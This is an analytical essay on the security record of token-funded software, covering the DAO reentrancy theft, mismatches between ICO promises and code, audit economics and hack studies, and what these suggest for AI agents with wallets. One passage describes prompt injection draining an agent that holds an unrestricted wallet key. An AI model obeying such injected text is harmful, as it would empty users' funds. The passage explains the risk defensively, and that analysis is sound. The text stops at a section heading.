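# What the Security Record of Token-Funded Software Suggests About AI Agents

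## Tokens, smart contracts, agents and the incentive to spend on security

A token-funded project is a software project that pays for its work, or rewards its team, mainly by selling or holding its own token. A token is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and that only allows new entries to be added. Since 2016, thieves have stolen billions of dollars from these projects. Because the ledger is public and the software usually is too, outsiders can reconstruct many of the thefts step by step. This is rare in computer security, where victims tend to keep the details private.

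Developers of AI agents (systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or wallets) now sell tokens too. If token funding made the earlier software easy to steal from, agents funded the same way should have the same weakness. If the thefts had other causes, agents may still be vulnerable, but changing how they are funded won't help much.

### Selling tokens

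The first common form of token sale was the initial coin offering, or ICO. A start-up publishes a "white paper" describing its planned product and sells tokens that will later be the only way to pay for it. According to *A Theory of ICOs* (Chod and Lyandres, 2018), Filecoin, a data-storage network, held the largest ICO of 2017, raising about $250 million by selling around 8% of a total supply of two billion tokens. ICOs together raised about $100 million in 2016 and $7 billion to $12 billion in the first half of 2018, according to estimates the paper collects. Many of the ventures had not yet begun research and development. Buyers had little information besides the white paper, and in most offerings they had no real say in how the team used the money.

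Later projects also sold tokens to venture funds or gave them to users as a reward for depositing money. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, likens these reward tokens to equity because they carry votes on how a project runs and often a claim on its earnings.

Token owners can sell sooner than owners of ordinary start-up shares. Exchanges may list a token soon after its sale, and many coin buyers cashed out early. Founders can also sell, unless a contract locks up their tokens for a time. "Short-horizon funding" here means any arrangement that lets the providers or recipients of the money cash out long before anyone knows the software's faults.

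### How a program holds money

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Like a person's account, it has an address and can own tokens. In a lending service, depositors send tokens to the contract, which pools them and records what it owes each depositor. A borrower posts collateral worth more than the loan, and the contract pays out the loan. If the collateral falls below a set value, outsiders may buy it at a discount and close the debt. No employee approves any of these steps. The contract gets prices from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data, so anyone who can falsify a price can borrow against collateral worth almost nothing.

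A DeFi (decentralized finance) protocol is a set of smart contracts that offers a financial service without a bank. Its value locked is the worth of what users have deposited. Werner and colleagues put value locked across DeFi at about $700 million at the start of 2020 and over $150 billion by April 2022. Protocols call one another's contracts, which lets developers build new services quickly but makes the protocols' combined behaviour hard to predict.

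Anyone can read a smart contract's code, and in most cases anyone can call it, so a thief can take time to study it. The thief can often rehearse cheaply too, because blockchain transactions are all-or-nothing. If one step fails, the whole sequence is reversed and the thief loses only a fee. This property also makes possible "flash loans", which need no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. An attacker with no capital can borrow a large sum for a few seconds and use it to exploit a badly designed contract.

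The ledger records a successful theft like any other payment, because the contract's rules allowed it, even if its designers never intended it. Usually nobody can reverse the payment without a special key or the agreement of the people who run the network. Many teams keep such a key, often in a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of key holders approve. The key lets a team repair a faulty contract, but it also gives thieves a second target. Bridges, for example, can be attacked through either the code or the keys. A bridge moves assets between blockchains by locking them on one and issuing claims on another, so whoever controls the locked assets controls everything that backs the claims.

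### Audits and bounties

An audit is a paid outside review of a project's code, usually before launch, that ends in a report. It covers only the code, version and components that the auditors examined. Later changes fall outside its scope, and the team's laptops, website and key holders commonly do too. A bug bounty is a standing reward for outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting it. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes auditors, who work for a fixed fee, from bounty hunters, whose pay depends on the flaws they find.

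Audits and bug bounties don't guarantee security. Werner and colleagues list several audited protocols that suffered serious exploits. The security researcher samczsun, in *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, calls bounties a passive measure because they make a protocol's security depend on which well-meaning hackers happen to look at it.

### Agents with wallets

A crypto wallet is essentially a private key, and whoever holds the key can sign transactions. An AI agent with a wallet is a language model connected to one. A user states a goal, the model plans the steps and calls tools to read prices or draft a transaction, and software signs and sends it. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that set up recurring purchases, sell when a token reaches a target price, or move idle money into lending protocols. The crudest design gives the agent the key itself.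 Newer account standards let the owner give the agent limited authority and withdraw it later. These limits matter because an attacker can plant text in what the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If the agent has an unrestricted key, one successful injection can empty the account.

Shen and colleagues counted 979 tokens tied to such projects on 1 September 2026, together worth $16.03 billion. But the 275 tokens they could follow from April 2025 had lost 36.4% of their combined value, and the median token in the larger group was worth only $234,397. There is a good deal of speculation on agents, but agents have so far done little business with each other. On one widely used payment system, 432,913 recorded payments moved $130,171, most of it on a single day when addresses passed the same dollars around.

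### Why a team might underspend

The argument tested here predates blockchains. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argued that problems follow when the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. It compared cash machine fraud across countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost never possible. Banks there grew careless and fraud became epidemic. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money better.

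A DeFi protocol fits that description fairly well. The team can fix the code and guard the keys, but the money belongs to the depositors. The team bears their losses only if law, contract or concern for its reputation compels it to repay them.

Models of coin offerings add a second gap, between the interests of the team and those of the people who bought its tokens. In Chod and Lyandres's basic model, a venture makes Q units at a cost of Q² and sells them at an uncertain price with expected value p. If we ignore risk aversion, a founder who owned everything would maximise pQ − Q² by making p/2 units. A founder who has sold tokens and kept only a fraction a of them still bears the whole cost, because any cash not invested stays with the founder. That founder collects only apQ, and so makes ap/2 units. A founder who keeps a fifth of the tokens therefore makes a fifth as much. *Initial Coin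 Offerings, Speculation, and Asset Tokenization* presents a related model in which unregulated offerings also lead to underproduction, though less so when the tokens work like equity.

These are models of output, and applying them to security is an inference. *A Theory of ICOs*, in the version Chod and Lyandres published in *Management Science* in 2021, also finds that token finance worsens underproduction but reduces founders' tendency to put in too little effort after selling equity. Security requires both purchased services and founders' own care, so a token sale might lead to too little spending on services without reducing that care.

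Interview participants in *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters* (2023) gave different accounts of how early insiders can sell their tokens. One recalled project after project complaining that Alameda, a trading firm that had invested in them, was selling their tokens, which he guessed were worth about a tenth of their listing price. Venture investors said their deal terms barred them from selling soon after investing. Both accounts can be true of different deals, so the lock-up period is one of the more useful facts to look for in any given case.

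*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models firms that guard clients' assets when the clients cannot observe how much the firms spend on security. Clients won't pay for protection that a firm cannot demonstrate, so firms underinvest. The attacker expects this and targets the clients' assets rather than the firm's own. A costly but credible signal, such as a security rating, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In the model, making firms liable for client losses works as well as letting clients see the spending directly.

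Public code mostly doesn't solve this problem, because few depositors can judge a contract by reading it, whereas anyone can see an auditor's logo on a website. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* notes that publicising security spending can raise a firm's market valuation, so firms have reason to display such signs of security. These signs can also be corrupted. Anderson described how, when European governments let vendors pay for the official evaluation of their own products, vendors had a motive to shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. A token-funded team is therefore likely to spend on visible assurance before the sale and neglect what investors can't see, such as key handling, monitoring and review of later changes.

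### A worked example

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, supply the arithmetic. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds with no extra security, S(z, v) the chance after spending z, and L the loss. The net benefit of spending z is

$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

L in their model is the loss *to the firm*, and the incentive argument turns on that definition.

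Suppose a protocol holds $50 million in deposits and a breach would take all of it. The chance of a breach over the next six months is 4%, and $300,000 of extra security would cut it to 2%. That spending would reduce expected losses by 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, for a net gain of $700,000. But if the team bears only a tenth of any loss, its own expected saving is $100,000, less than the $300,000 cost, so it declines.

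The package is all-or-nothing, which may exaggerate the effect. Gordon and Loeb also use smooth curves, which let a firm spend any amount on security. Their simplest curve, S = v/(αz + 1), fits the example if α is 1/300,000. The best spending is then (√(vαL) − 1)/α, or zero if that is negative.

| Share of the loss the team bears | Team's expected saving from the $300,000 package | Saving less cost | Best spending on the smooth curve |
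|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | +$700,000 | about $475,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 | 0 | about $124,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | −$150,000 | nothing |
| 10% | $100,000 | −$200,000 | nothing |

Even with the smooth curve, a team that bears a tenth of the losses buys no extra security, because any share below 15% is too small to make even the first useful dollar worth spending.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Here that limit is about $736,000 for the whole loss, or about $74,000 for a team that bears a tenth of it. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007) presented the 37% as a general rule, but the proof covers only two families of curves and assumes no fixed costs, and an audit is mostly fixed cost. The model also leaves out catastrophic losses, for which its assumption of indifference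 to risk does not hold, and a breach that takes everything may well be catastrophic for the depositors.

Suppose the team holds $10 million of its own token and a breach would halve the price. It stands to lose $5 million, a tenth of the deposits. If it sells half its tokens first, its exposure falls to a twentieth. If it instead holds $30 million that it cannot sell for two years, its exposure is 30% and the package breaks even. A short horizon therefore weakens the incentive to spend on security, but a team with a large locked holding has more at stake than a salaried team with no token. By this argument, security problems are more likely when teams have sold their tokens or soon will, or when the tokens are worth so little that teams have almost nothing to lose. The median agent token's entire market value, $234,397, would not pay for the security package in the example.

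### Other explanations for the thefts

Perhaps thieves target these projects mainly because the money is easy to steal, and funding has little to do with it. Ahnert and colleagues include in their model the share of assets that an attacker can carry off, and they suggest it may be high at cryptocurrency exchanges, citing the 2021 theft of more than $150 million in client assets from BitMart. Size also attracts thieves. In the model in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026), attackers weigh the bigger prize at a larger firm against its stronger defences. On this view, a protocol with $50 million in an open contract would draw thieves however its founders had raised their money.

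The attackers may also be very good. *Four Layers of DeFi Risk*, published by OpenZeppelin, a firm that sells security services, attributes the vast majority of major incidents over three years to operations around the contracts rather than the contracts themselves. Its example is the exchange Bybit. Intruders spent more than two weeks inside the systems of Bybit's wallet provider, then altered the page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff signed something different from what the page showed. More contract auditing would not have caught this attack.

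Anderson had a statistical reason to expect attackers to win even against rich defenders. If a product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds 10,000, and has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper mistakenly gives 100,000 and 10%, which understates the defender's disadvantage.) Defenders can overcome this disadvantage if the critical part is small enough for them to find nearly all its bugs, and smart contracts are far smaller than the operating system Anderson had in mind. His argument probably applies better to the staff, suppliers, websites and signing tools around the contract.

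A simpler possible explanation is that the code is new. Nobody has yet had time to find its faults, and a fresh combination of existing protocols is new even when each part is old. Another possible cause is haste, which is common throughout the software industry. Anderson called "ship it on Tuesday" and fix it by version 3 perfectly rational in markets where the first product to gather users tends to win. Rass and Pinzger (2023), in *Incentive-Based Software Security*, observe that security earns no revenue of its own, and the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that private firms in general may rationally underinvest in security because part of the damage falls on others. If these industry-wide incentives are the cause, token-funded teams are like other start-ups but with more money exposed to attackers.

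Each explanation leads to different expectations about who loses money, when, and by what route.

| Explanation | Who gets robbed | When | How the thieves get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Projects whose teams have sold tokens and owe depositors nothing, more often than equally rich projects whose teams are exposed | After insiders can sell, and through later neglect | Where investors don't look: keys, monitoring, changes outside the audit scope |
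| Easy money | Whoever holds most, including exchanges and firms with no token | Whenever balances are large | Any route |
| Skilled attackers | Careful and careless targets alike | After weeks or months of preparation | Staff, suppliers, signing tools |
| New code | Any recent launch or upgrade, however funded | Early, with risk falling as code ages | Coding faults and untested combinations |
| Everyone ships fast | Token-funded projects and other start-ups in the same race, at similar rates | Soon after hurried releases | Faults that a few more weeks of testing would have caught |

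The explanations can be true at once, and they interact. If theft gets easier, a team that bears the whole loss should spend more. Doubling the breach risk in the worked example to 8% raises that team's best spending from $475,000 to about $795,000, and raises it from nothing to about $46,000 for the team that bears a tenth. A team that barely reacts to growing danger is therefore better evidence of weak incentives than a team that was merely robbed. Low spending alone is weaker evidence, because in Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, some things are so vulnerable that protecting them isn't worth the money, and even a team with perfect incentives would spend nothing.

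Simple comparisons can mislead. Gandal, Moore and colleagues point out in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms often invest in security after a breach, so raw data can show more precautions alongside more attacks. DeFi comparisons have a similar problem, because the richest protocols probably buy the most audits and also attract the most skilled thieves. Attacks also come in clusters, which Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) build into their extension of Gordon and Loeb's model. Five thefts in one season may be the work of one group, and so provide less evidence about the effect of how the victims raised their money than five independent thefts would.

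## The DAO and the coin offerings of 2017

The first very large theft from a token-funded project was from The DAO, about a month after it raised its money. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. Buyers sent in ether, received tokens, and were to vote on which projects the fund should back. By late May 2016 it had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), a post on the computer security blog Hacking Distributed, called for a halt because the fund's voting rules gave investors reasons to vote against their real preferences. The thief used a different problem.

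Warnings about the actual bug came in June. On Friday the 10th, Peter Vessenes published a blog post about a flaw that let the recipient of a payment call back into the paying contract and collect again. Least Authority, a security firm, had already identified the problem in an audit of the Ethereum virtual machine, the system that runs Ethereum's contracts, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). Within days of Vessenes's post, someone using the name eththrowa had found the same pattern in The DAO's code for paying dividends, as CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported.

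Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, announced upgrades and wrote on 12 June that the bug was not "putting any DAO funds at risk today" (ITPro, *Hacker makes off with $60 million in cryptocurrency*). The DAO hadn't earned anything yet, so its dividend account held nothing to steal.

By then the attacker was probably just waiting out a mandatory delay. Holders who wanted to leave The DAO could "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new child fund, but a split proposal had to stay open for a week first. The theft began on 17 June, so the attacker must have filed the proposal, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", by 10 June.

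### How the thief withdrew the same money repeatedly

The split code moved a holder's ether to the child fund, then paid out any dividend, and only then set the holder's balance to zero. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can run that contract's own code, and this happens even if the payment is for nothing. An attacker can use that moment to call the paying contract again before it has finished its work, which is called reentrancy. Suppose the attacker holds tokens worth 100 ether:

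1. The attacker's contract calls the split function. The DAO reads a balance of 100 and moves 100 ether to the child fund.
2. The DAO sends the attacker's contract its dividend, a tiny fraction of one ether. The payment runs the attacker's code.
3. That code calls the split function again. The first call hasn't reached the line that sets the balance to zero, so The DAO still reads 100 and moves another 100 ether.
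4. The cycle repeats until it reaches Ethereum's limit on nested calls, after about thirty rounds. By then 100 ether's worth of tokens has moved about 3,000 ether.
5. Before the calls finish, the attacker's code transfers the tokens to a second account. The DAO then sets the first account to zero, but it is already empty. The second account sends the tokens back and the attacker starts again.

Setting the balance to zero before making any payment would have prevented the attack. The developers had written a fix, but it only made the dividend function record its payment before sending it. This would have failed because the dividend function would still have sent a payment of zero, which would have run the attacker's code, and the split function would still have updated the balance last. Reviewers who checked one function at a time could easily have missed the fault, because it lay in how the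 two functions worked together.

The thief took 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund. WithSecure (2016) valued it at about $53 million, and *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) put the loss at more than $60 million. The dollar figures vary because ether's price dropped sharply during the theft. Friendly hackers then used the same exploit to move the remaining ether, originally worth around $100 million, into a fund of their own, according to Hacking Distributed (2016).

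The DAO's rules stopped the thief from withdrawing from the child fund for about 27 days. On the day of the theft, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a proposed "soft fork", a rule change that would make the network reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children. Developers dropped the idea after researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network. On 20 July most of the network instead adopted a "hard fork", which rewrote the ledger's balances to put the ether in a contract where token holders could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

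Short-horizon funding doesn't explain this theft well, because no founder had sold out and left, the ether was still in the contract, and its owners had the votes. The new-code and easy-money explanations fit better, since the contract was weeks old and held $150 million that anyone could try to extract. The gap between the people who could fix the code and the people who owned the money may have mattered a little, because Tual's reassurance put mostly other people's ether at risk. But the theft came only five days after his post, and the fix he had wouldn't have worked.

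Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, also advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in most contracts until they had more experience with such bugs. In September 2017, the coin offering for the Kin token raised $98.8 million from the public in two weeks.

### Checking promises against code

Kin was one of the fifty largest coin offerings of 2017, which together raised about $2.6 billion. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared what the promoters of all fifty told buyers with what the smart contracts did. They collected the promises from white papers, sale agreements and public posts, then went through the source code function by function to work out what each part was for.

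They looked for three protections. The first was a limit on supply, since a team that can create tokens at will can dilute everyone else's holdings. Some projects also promised to "burn", or permanently destroy, certain tokens. The second was vesting, which releases insiders' tokens gradually so that founders can't sell everything at once and leave. The third concerned changes to the contract. If somebody kept the power to rewrite the token's rules, buyers would expect the marketing to mention it.

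These protections didn't have to be in code, but the promoters' main argument for doing without banks, regulators and venture capitalists was that code would enforce the terms automatically. Buyers also had little else to rely on, because many issuers were hard to sue and it was unclear which legal claims would succeed.

Cohney and colleagues could read the contracts of 45 projects. Four others had published the relevant code only in machine-readable form, and Filecoin had not released a token or any code.

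| Promise | Projects that made it | Put it in the code | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited supply | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Burning of tokens | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Vesting for insiders | 36 | 11 | 25 |

Nine of the 45 didn't promise vesting at all. Twelve of the 50 projects had code that let someone alter the token after the sale, and eight of those had not told buyers. Cohney and colleagues also scored 49 of the projects from zero to four, with one point for each kind of mismatch between promise and code. Fourteen had no mismatch, and one, Monaco, had all four.

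The power to change a token could be broad. Polybius, a planned digital bank, used a main contract that pointed to a second contract containing the token's rules. The owner could point the main contract to new rules, which took effect after three days for every holder who had not opted out. The sale terms mentioned changing the contract only as a way to switch on voting for token holders.

### Kin's vesting promise

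Kik Interactive, which ran a messaging service with about 300 million registered users, created Kin. Its white paper described ten trillion tokens. One trillion were for sale, three trillion would go to Kik, and six trillion would go to a Kin Foundation that was meant to take over the project gradually. Kik would receive its tokens in ten equal quarterly instalments. The foundation would release 0.061% of its remaining tokens each day, or about 20% a year. Kik even published a projection that about 4.6 trillion would still be locked on 12 March 2019, which is 435 days after the assumed start:

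$$6 \text{ trillion} \times (1 - 0.00061)^{435} \approx 4.6 \text{ trillion}.$$

The contract capped the supply and implemented Kik's quarterly schedule faithfully. But Cohney and colleagues found no code for the foundation's daily release, which covered twice as many tokens. Whoever held the private keys to a separate trustee contract controlled the foundation's tokens. The token's code did not keep them separate from Kik's, so buyers had to rely on the organisations' ordinary legal arrangements, if there were any.

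Missing code doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Founders can honour a vesting schedule written into an employment contract, and some promoters never said that code would enforce their terms. Cohney and colleagues also acknowledge that the fifty largest offerings may not be typical. Still, a team can change a promise at any time if it isn't written into the code. One project, NaPoleonX, changed its vesting terms halfway through its sale.

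### Who sold early, and what lock-ups signalled

The buyers had short horizons too. *ICO investors* (Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli, 2019) covers 306 offerings that raised over $6.2 billion between March 2016 and March 2018. The average offering had about 4,700 contributors, and the median investor put in $1,200. Token transfers on the public ledger showed that the typical investor sold a substantial part of their holding soon after the offering, before the product existed.

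Larger investors could often buy in an earlier, private round, at a median discount of 30%. If they paid $0.70 for a token that the public bought at $1.00, and the market price was then $0.90, they could sell for a gain of 29% while public buyers were down 10%. Large investors sold sooner after a private round with a big discount, and other investors' returns were lower. This evidence depends on treating each wallet as one person. That seems reasonable for most buyers, because in offerings that checked customers' identities, the number of buyers the issuer reported was close to the number of wallets.

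Few offerings had any way to hold money back until the team delivered. Only 4% set milestones for releasing the funds, and only 4% gave the money to an independent custodian. Most locked up at least some of the tokens held by the company and its founders, for an average of 1.1 years.

It is less clear how buyers should interpret a lock-up. Among the fifty largest offerings of 2017, tokens whose promoters promised vesting earned better returns up to the end of 2018 than tokens without such a promise. The standard economic explanation is that founders who expect a project to fail won't agree to hold its tokens. But across a larger sample of 759 offerings that began before 2021, announcing a resale restriction was associated with market-adjusted twelve-month returns that were 37.6% lower on average. Investors may have worried that a locked-up team couldn't raise cash in an emergency, or doubted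 that the lock would hold. The larger sample probably deserves more weight, since the smaller one covers only one boom and bust. Ventures that kept more of their tokens did raise more money, about 0.3% more for each 1% increase in the share they kept. Buyers seem to have valued a founder's willingness to keep a stake, but a promise not to sell it did little for the token's later price.

An average lock-up of 1.1 years would have ended by about early 2019, even for offerings made late in 2017. By January 2019, 11 of the fifty largest offerings had not released even an early version or a demo. Polybius had released something, but not the product in its white paper. In cases like these, insiders could sell before anyone had a product to test for faults, which is the situation the incentive argument warns about. But these figures measure delivery and don't include thefts, and a project that never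 ships has little software to steal from.

### Did broken promises mean weak code?

Cohney and colleagues say they did not carry out a security audit. They checked what each part of a contract was meant to do and left it to others to check whether it worked. Their results therefore don't show whether a contract could be robbed, since one that enforces every promise, including vesting, can still have The DAO's bug.

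Leaving promises out of the code may even have made contracts safer, since every extra rule is more code to get wrong. Brendan Eich of the Basic Attention Token project told Cohney and colleagues that his team wanted "simple, do-as-few-things-as-possible smart contracts" because it had seen other projects get into trouble with complicated ones. His team put its vesting rules in a separate contract, which most teams could presumably have done too. Skipping vesting code altogether may have reduced the amount of code open to attack, but it may also have increased what a team could lose if someone stole its keys. A thief with the keys to Kin's trustee contract would have controlled the foundation's six trillion tokens.

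The 2017 offerings provide more evidence about what buyers checked. Tokens with coded vesting earned no more than tokens whose promoters had only promised it. Of the five most visited websites that rated coin offerings, four did not analyse code, and the fifth barely did. Checking whether a contract contains a vesting rule is much easier than finding a reentrancy bug, so buyers who didn't check for the rule were unlikely to find the bug. A team that spent heavily on secure code could expect little reward from these buyers.

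However, Lauren Rhue found that tokens had lower market values when Etherscan, a website for viewing Ethereum's ledger, identified bugs in them. Cohney and colleagues cite her work as the only other analysis they knew of on code and market value. Some promoters also advertised rewards for outside reviews of their code, presumably because they thought buyers would care. Both facts are compatible with buyers never reading code, since they could rely on public warnings and audit reports instead. Rhue's result gives teams a reason to avoid publicly known bugs, but much less reason to look for unknown ones.

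Ernst & Young estimated in early 2018 that thieves had stolen more than 10% of the $3.7 billion raised in coin offerings, according to a Reuters report that Cohney and colleagues cite. Positive.com, in an industry study they also cite, counted an average of five security vulnerabilities per project. Neither figure shows that token sales caused these problems. That would take a comparison between these projects and similar start-ups that raised money in other ways, or at least between the offerings that kept their promises in code and those that didn't.

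Paragon, which sold a token for the cannabis industry, shows how much the two kinds of checking could differ. Its code repository included a certificate from the consultancy ABDK, which had found no major flaws that would prevent secure use of the contract, though it said the team should make the contract's transfer fee clear. When Cohney and colleagues modelled that fee, they found that it destroyed some tokens with every transfer and, after enough transfers, would use up the entire supply. Both assessments could be right, because the fee would do this without anyone hacking the contract.

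## Who pays for audits and bug bounties, and whether they help

By 2020, buyers who couldn't check a project's code could look for an audit report instead. The protocol's team or foundation normally pays for both the report and any bug bounty from the same funds. Depositors usually have no say in how much it spends on either.

Audits are voluntary, and auditors need no licence and share no standard for what an audit must cover. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, an analysis of 160 reports from 26 leading firms, found wide differences in how auditors define an audit's scope, rate the severity of flaws and check that the client has fixed them. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues (2023) concluded that audits can catch faults in a contract's logic and in its interactions with other protocols, but that auditors are poor at communicating and at following up on fixes, and miss some kinds of attack altogether.

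Landsman and colleagues ran the largest study of what this spending achieves, matching nearly 10,000 audit reports to 4,108 DeFi protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% of the protocols had an audit before launch. Only 4% had a bounty by then, and only 5% had raised outside money. About 4% were hacked within six months of launch, and the average hack cost more than $20 million.

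Most of these protocols were small. The median held about $320,000 one day after launch, while the average was $22 million. Results averaged across protocols therefore mostly describe projects that few skilled thieves would bother with, but most of the stolen money came from a few large ones.

Nearly 80% of the hacks came within 180 days of launch. This fits the new-code explanation better than the weak-incentives one, since insiders often can't sell their tokens for a year or more. But these figures may make old protocols look safer than they are, because many projects fade away and thieves have no reason to attack an empty contract.

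### Which protocols buy audits

Landsman and colleagues estimated how each feature of a protocol changes the odds that it has an audit before launch, holding the other features constant. They also separated the leading auditors from the rest, defining the leaders as the three firms with the largest share of newly launched protocols over the previous six months. At first these were CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken. This definition measures popularity, which may not reflect the quality of the work.

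The table converts their estimates into odds. A figure of 2 means that the feature doubles the odds compared with having no audit.

| Feature of the protocol | Any audit | Leading auditor | Other auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an oracle | 2.16 | 2.06 | 2.22 |
| Runs on several blockchains | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Raised $3 million before launch, compared with nothing | 1.96 | 2.11 | 1.82 |
| Has 11,000 Twitter followers, compared with 14 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
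| Has a token on an exchange before launch | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.21 (could be chance) |
| Has a public code repository | 0.89 (could be chance) | 0.71 (could be chance) | 1.08 (could be chance) |

A protocol with a 46% chance of having an audit would have about a 62% chance if it had also raised $3 million. This is hard to square with the simple claim that speculative money takes resources away from security. Protocols whose tokens were listed on an exchange before the product opened were also more likely to have audits, and these early listings are the closest thing in the data to short-horizon funding.

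The figures fit better with the idea that speculative money buys assurance that investors can see. Public code and frequent changes to it, which might indicate a serious engineering team, did not predict an audit. Protocols with larger deposits on their first day were more likely to hire the less popular auditors, but not the leading ones, while exchange listing went mainly with the leading ones. (The audit may have attracted some of those deposits, so this comparison is less clear than it looks.)

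But teams also seem to respond to real danger. Protocols that used oracles or ran on multiple blockchains, both of which give thieves extra ways in, had more audits. Funded projects also buy more audits, but the evidence for Landsman and colleagues' conclusion that they prefer leading auditors is thin. Raising $3 million multiplied the odds of hiring a leading auditor by 2.11 and the odds of hiring another auditor by 1.82, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

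### What the team gets for its money

A team can gain from an audit even if the audit finds nothing. Earlier research that Landsman and colleagues review found that token prices rise when projects announce audits, and that audited protocols attract more deposits. Prices rose by 2.8% to 4.6%, depending on how many days after the report one counts, or by roughly 2% to 3.4% after subtracting Bitcoin's price movements. These figures come from about 300 reports on tokens with good price records, which mostly belong to larger projects. Some of the gain may reflect other good news that teams announced at the same time.

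The median token in that group had a market value of about $37 million, so a rise of 2.8% was worth about $1 million. Fees started at $5,000 for Quantstamp, OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits, according to the DeFi Security Alliance, and at $9,000 for Hacken. TechRate offered audits from $250. Auditing long or complicated code costs much more, but a team that holds a fifth of its tokens could still earn back a six-figure fee from the announcement.

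Token prices reacted about the same whether the audit report listed many flaws or few, so buyers didn't seem to reward thoroughness. This evidence is ambiguous, since a long list can mean either bad code or careful auditors. Still, a team that cared only about its token's price would have little reason to pay for a more thorough audit.

An auditor's reputation also affects the value of the report. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* (Knechel, Maex and Park, 2025) found that auditors build their reputations partly through good work and partly through activity on Twitter, and that the market valued an audit most when the auditor had both. When thieves robbed a protocol soon after its audit, the auditor's other recent clients suffered too. That gives auditors a reason to be careful and clients a reason to care which other projects their auditor takes on.

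### Did an audit lower the risk of a hack?

In the simplest comparison, which holds the other measured features constant, audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of a hack, enough to turn a 4% risk into about 5.3%. Landsman and colleagues don't believe that audits cause hacks. They argue that teams with complicated or risky protocols buy more audits and also attract more thieves, much as a neighbourhood may have a police station because it has a lot of crime.

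They tried to remove this effect by matching. They estimated how likely each protocol was to have an audit from its features, then paired audited protocols with unaudited ones that had been about equally likely to get one, which gave 1,425 pairs. Audited protocols were about twice as likely as unaudited ones to use an oracle or run on several blockchains before matching, but the two groups looked nearly the same afterward.

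In the matched sample, audited protocols had about 16% higher odds of a hack than unaudited ones, but the difference could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from about 18% lower odds to 62% higher. Only about 4% of the matched protocols were hacked, or about a hundred in total, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from audits, though it would probably have detected a reduction of half or more. Matching also dropped about 600 audited protocols that had no good match, including many of the best-funded ones, so the result is least informative about the projects with the most money at stake.

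Matching can only account for measured features. It can miss, for example, that a careful team may both buy audits and write better code. Economists often deal with this by using an "instrument", something that pushes some protocols towards an audit but has no other connection with hacks. Landsman and colleagues used an August 2022 public notice in which the FBI advised investors to check that a DeFi protocol had independent audits. They reasoned that the notice would have the most effect on protocols that token holders govern by vote, because those holders could demand an audit.

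After the notice, these protocols were about 11 percentage points more likely to have an audit than otherwise expected. Landsman and colleagues used only that increase to estimate the effect of audits on hacks, and again found no statistically significant effect. But the estimate, 0.382 with a standard error of 1.582, is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The notice also had a weaker effect on auditing than economists usually want from an instrument, and it may have changed behaviour in other ways, for instance by making depositors more cautious.

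The matched comparison is the better evidence, and it suggests that simply having an audit doesn't protect a protocol much. One reason may be that audits vary so much. Another may be that an audit attracts deposits, which make the protocol a richer target, so an audit could make the code safer without reducing the number of hacks. The study controls for deposits on the first day but not for their later growth.

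A protocol's function seems to have mattered more than whether it had been audited. In the full sample, lending protocols had about four times the odds of a hack, and protocols on several blockchains had about twice. Lending protocols hold large pools of collateral and depend on outside prices, so both the easy-money and new-code explanations fit their higher odds.

The regressions also contain a result on funding that Landsman and colleagues don't discuss. In the full sample, protocols that had raised money were not clearly more likely to be hacked. In the matched sample, the odds of a hack were almost four times as high for a protocol that had raised $3 million as for one that had raised nothing. This is the study's strongest support for the idea that outside funding and weak security go together, but it is probably based on only about 110 funded protocols, with perhaps one or two dozen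 hacks among them. Funded projects also tend to be more prominent, and their deposits may have grown more after launch. By contrast, protocols with an exchange-listed token had about the same hack risk as others at launch, and a slightly lower risk in a month-by-month comparison.

### Leading auditors and bounties

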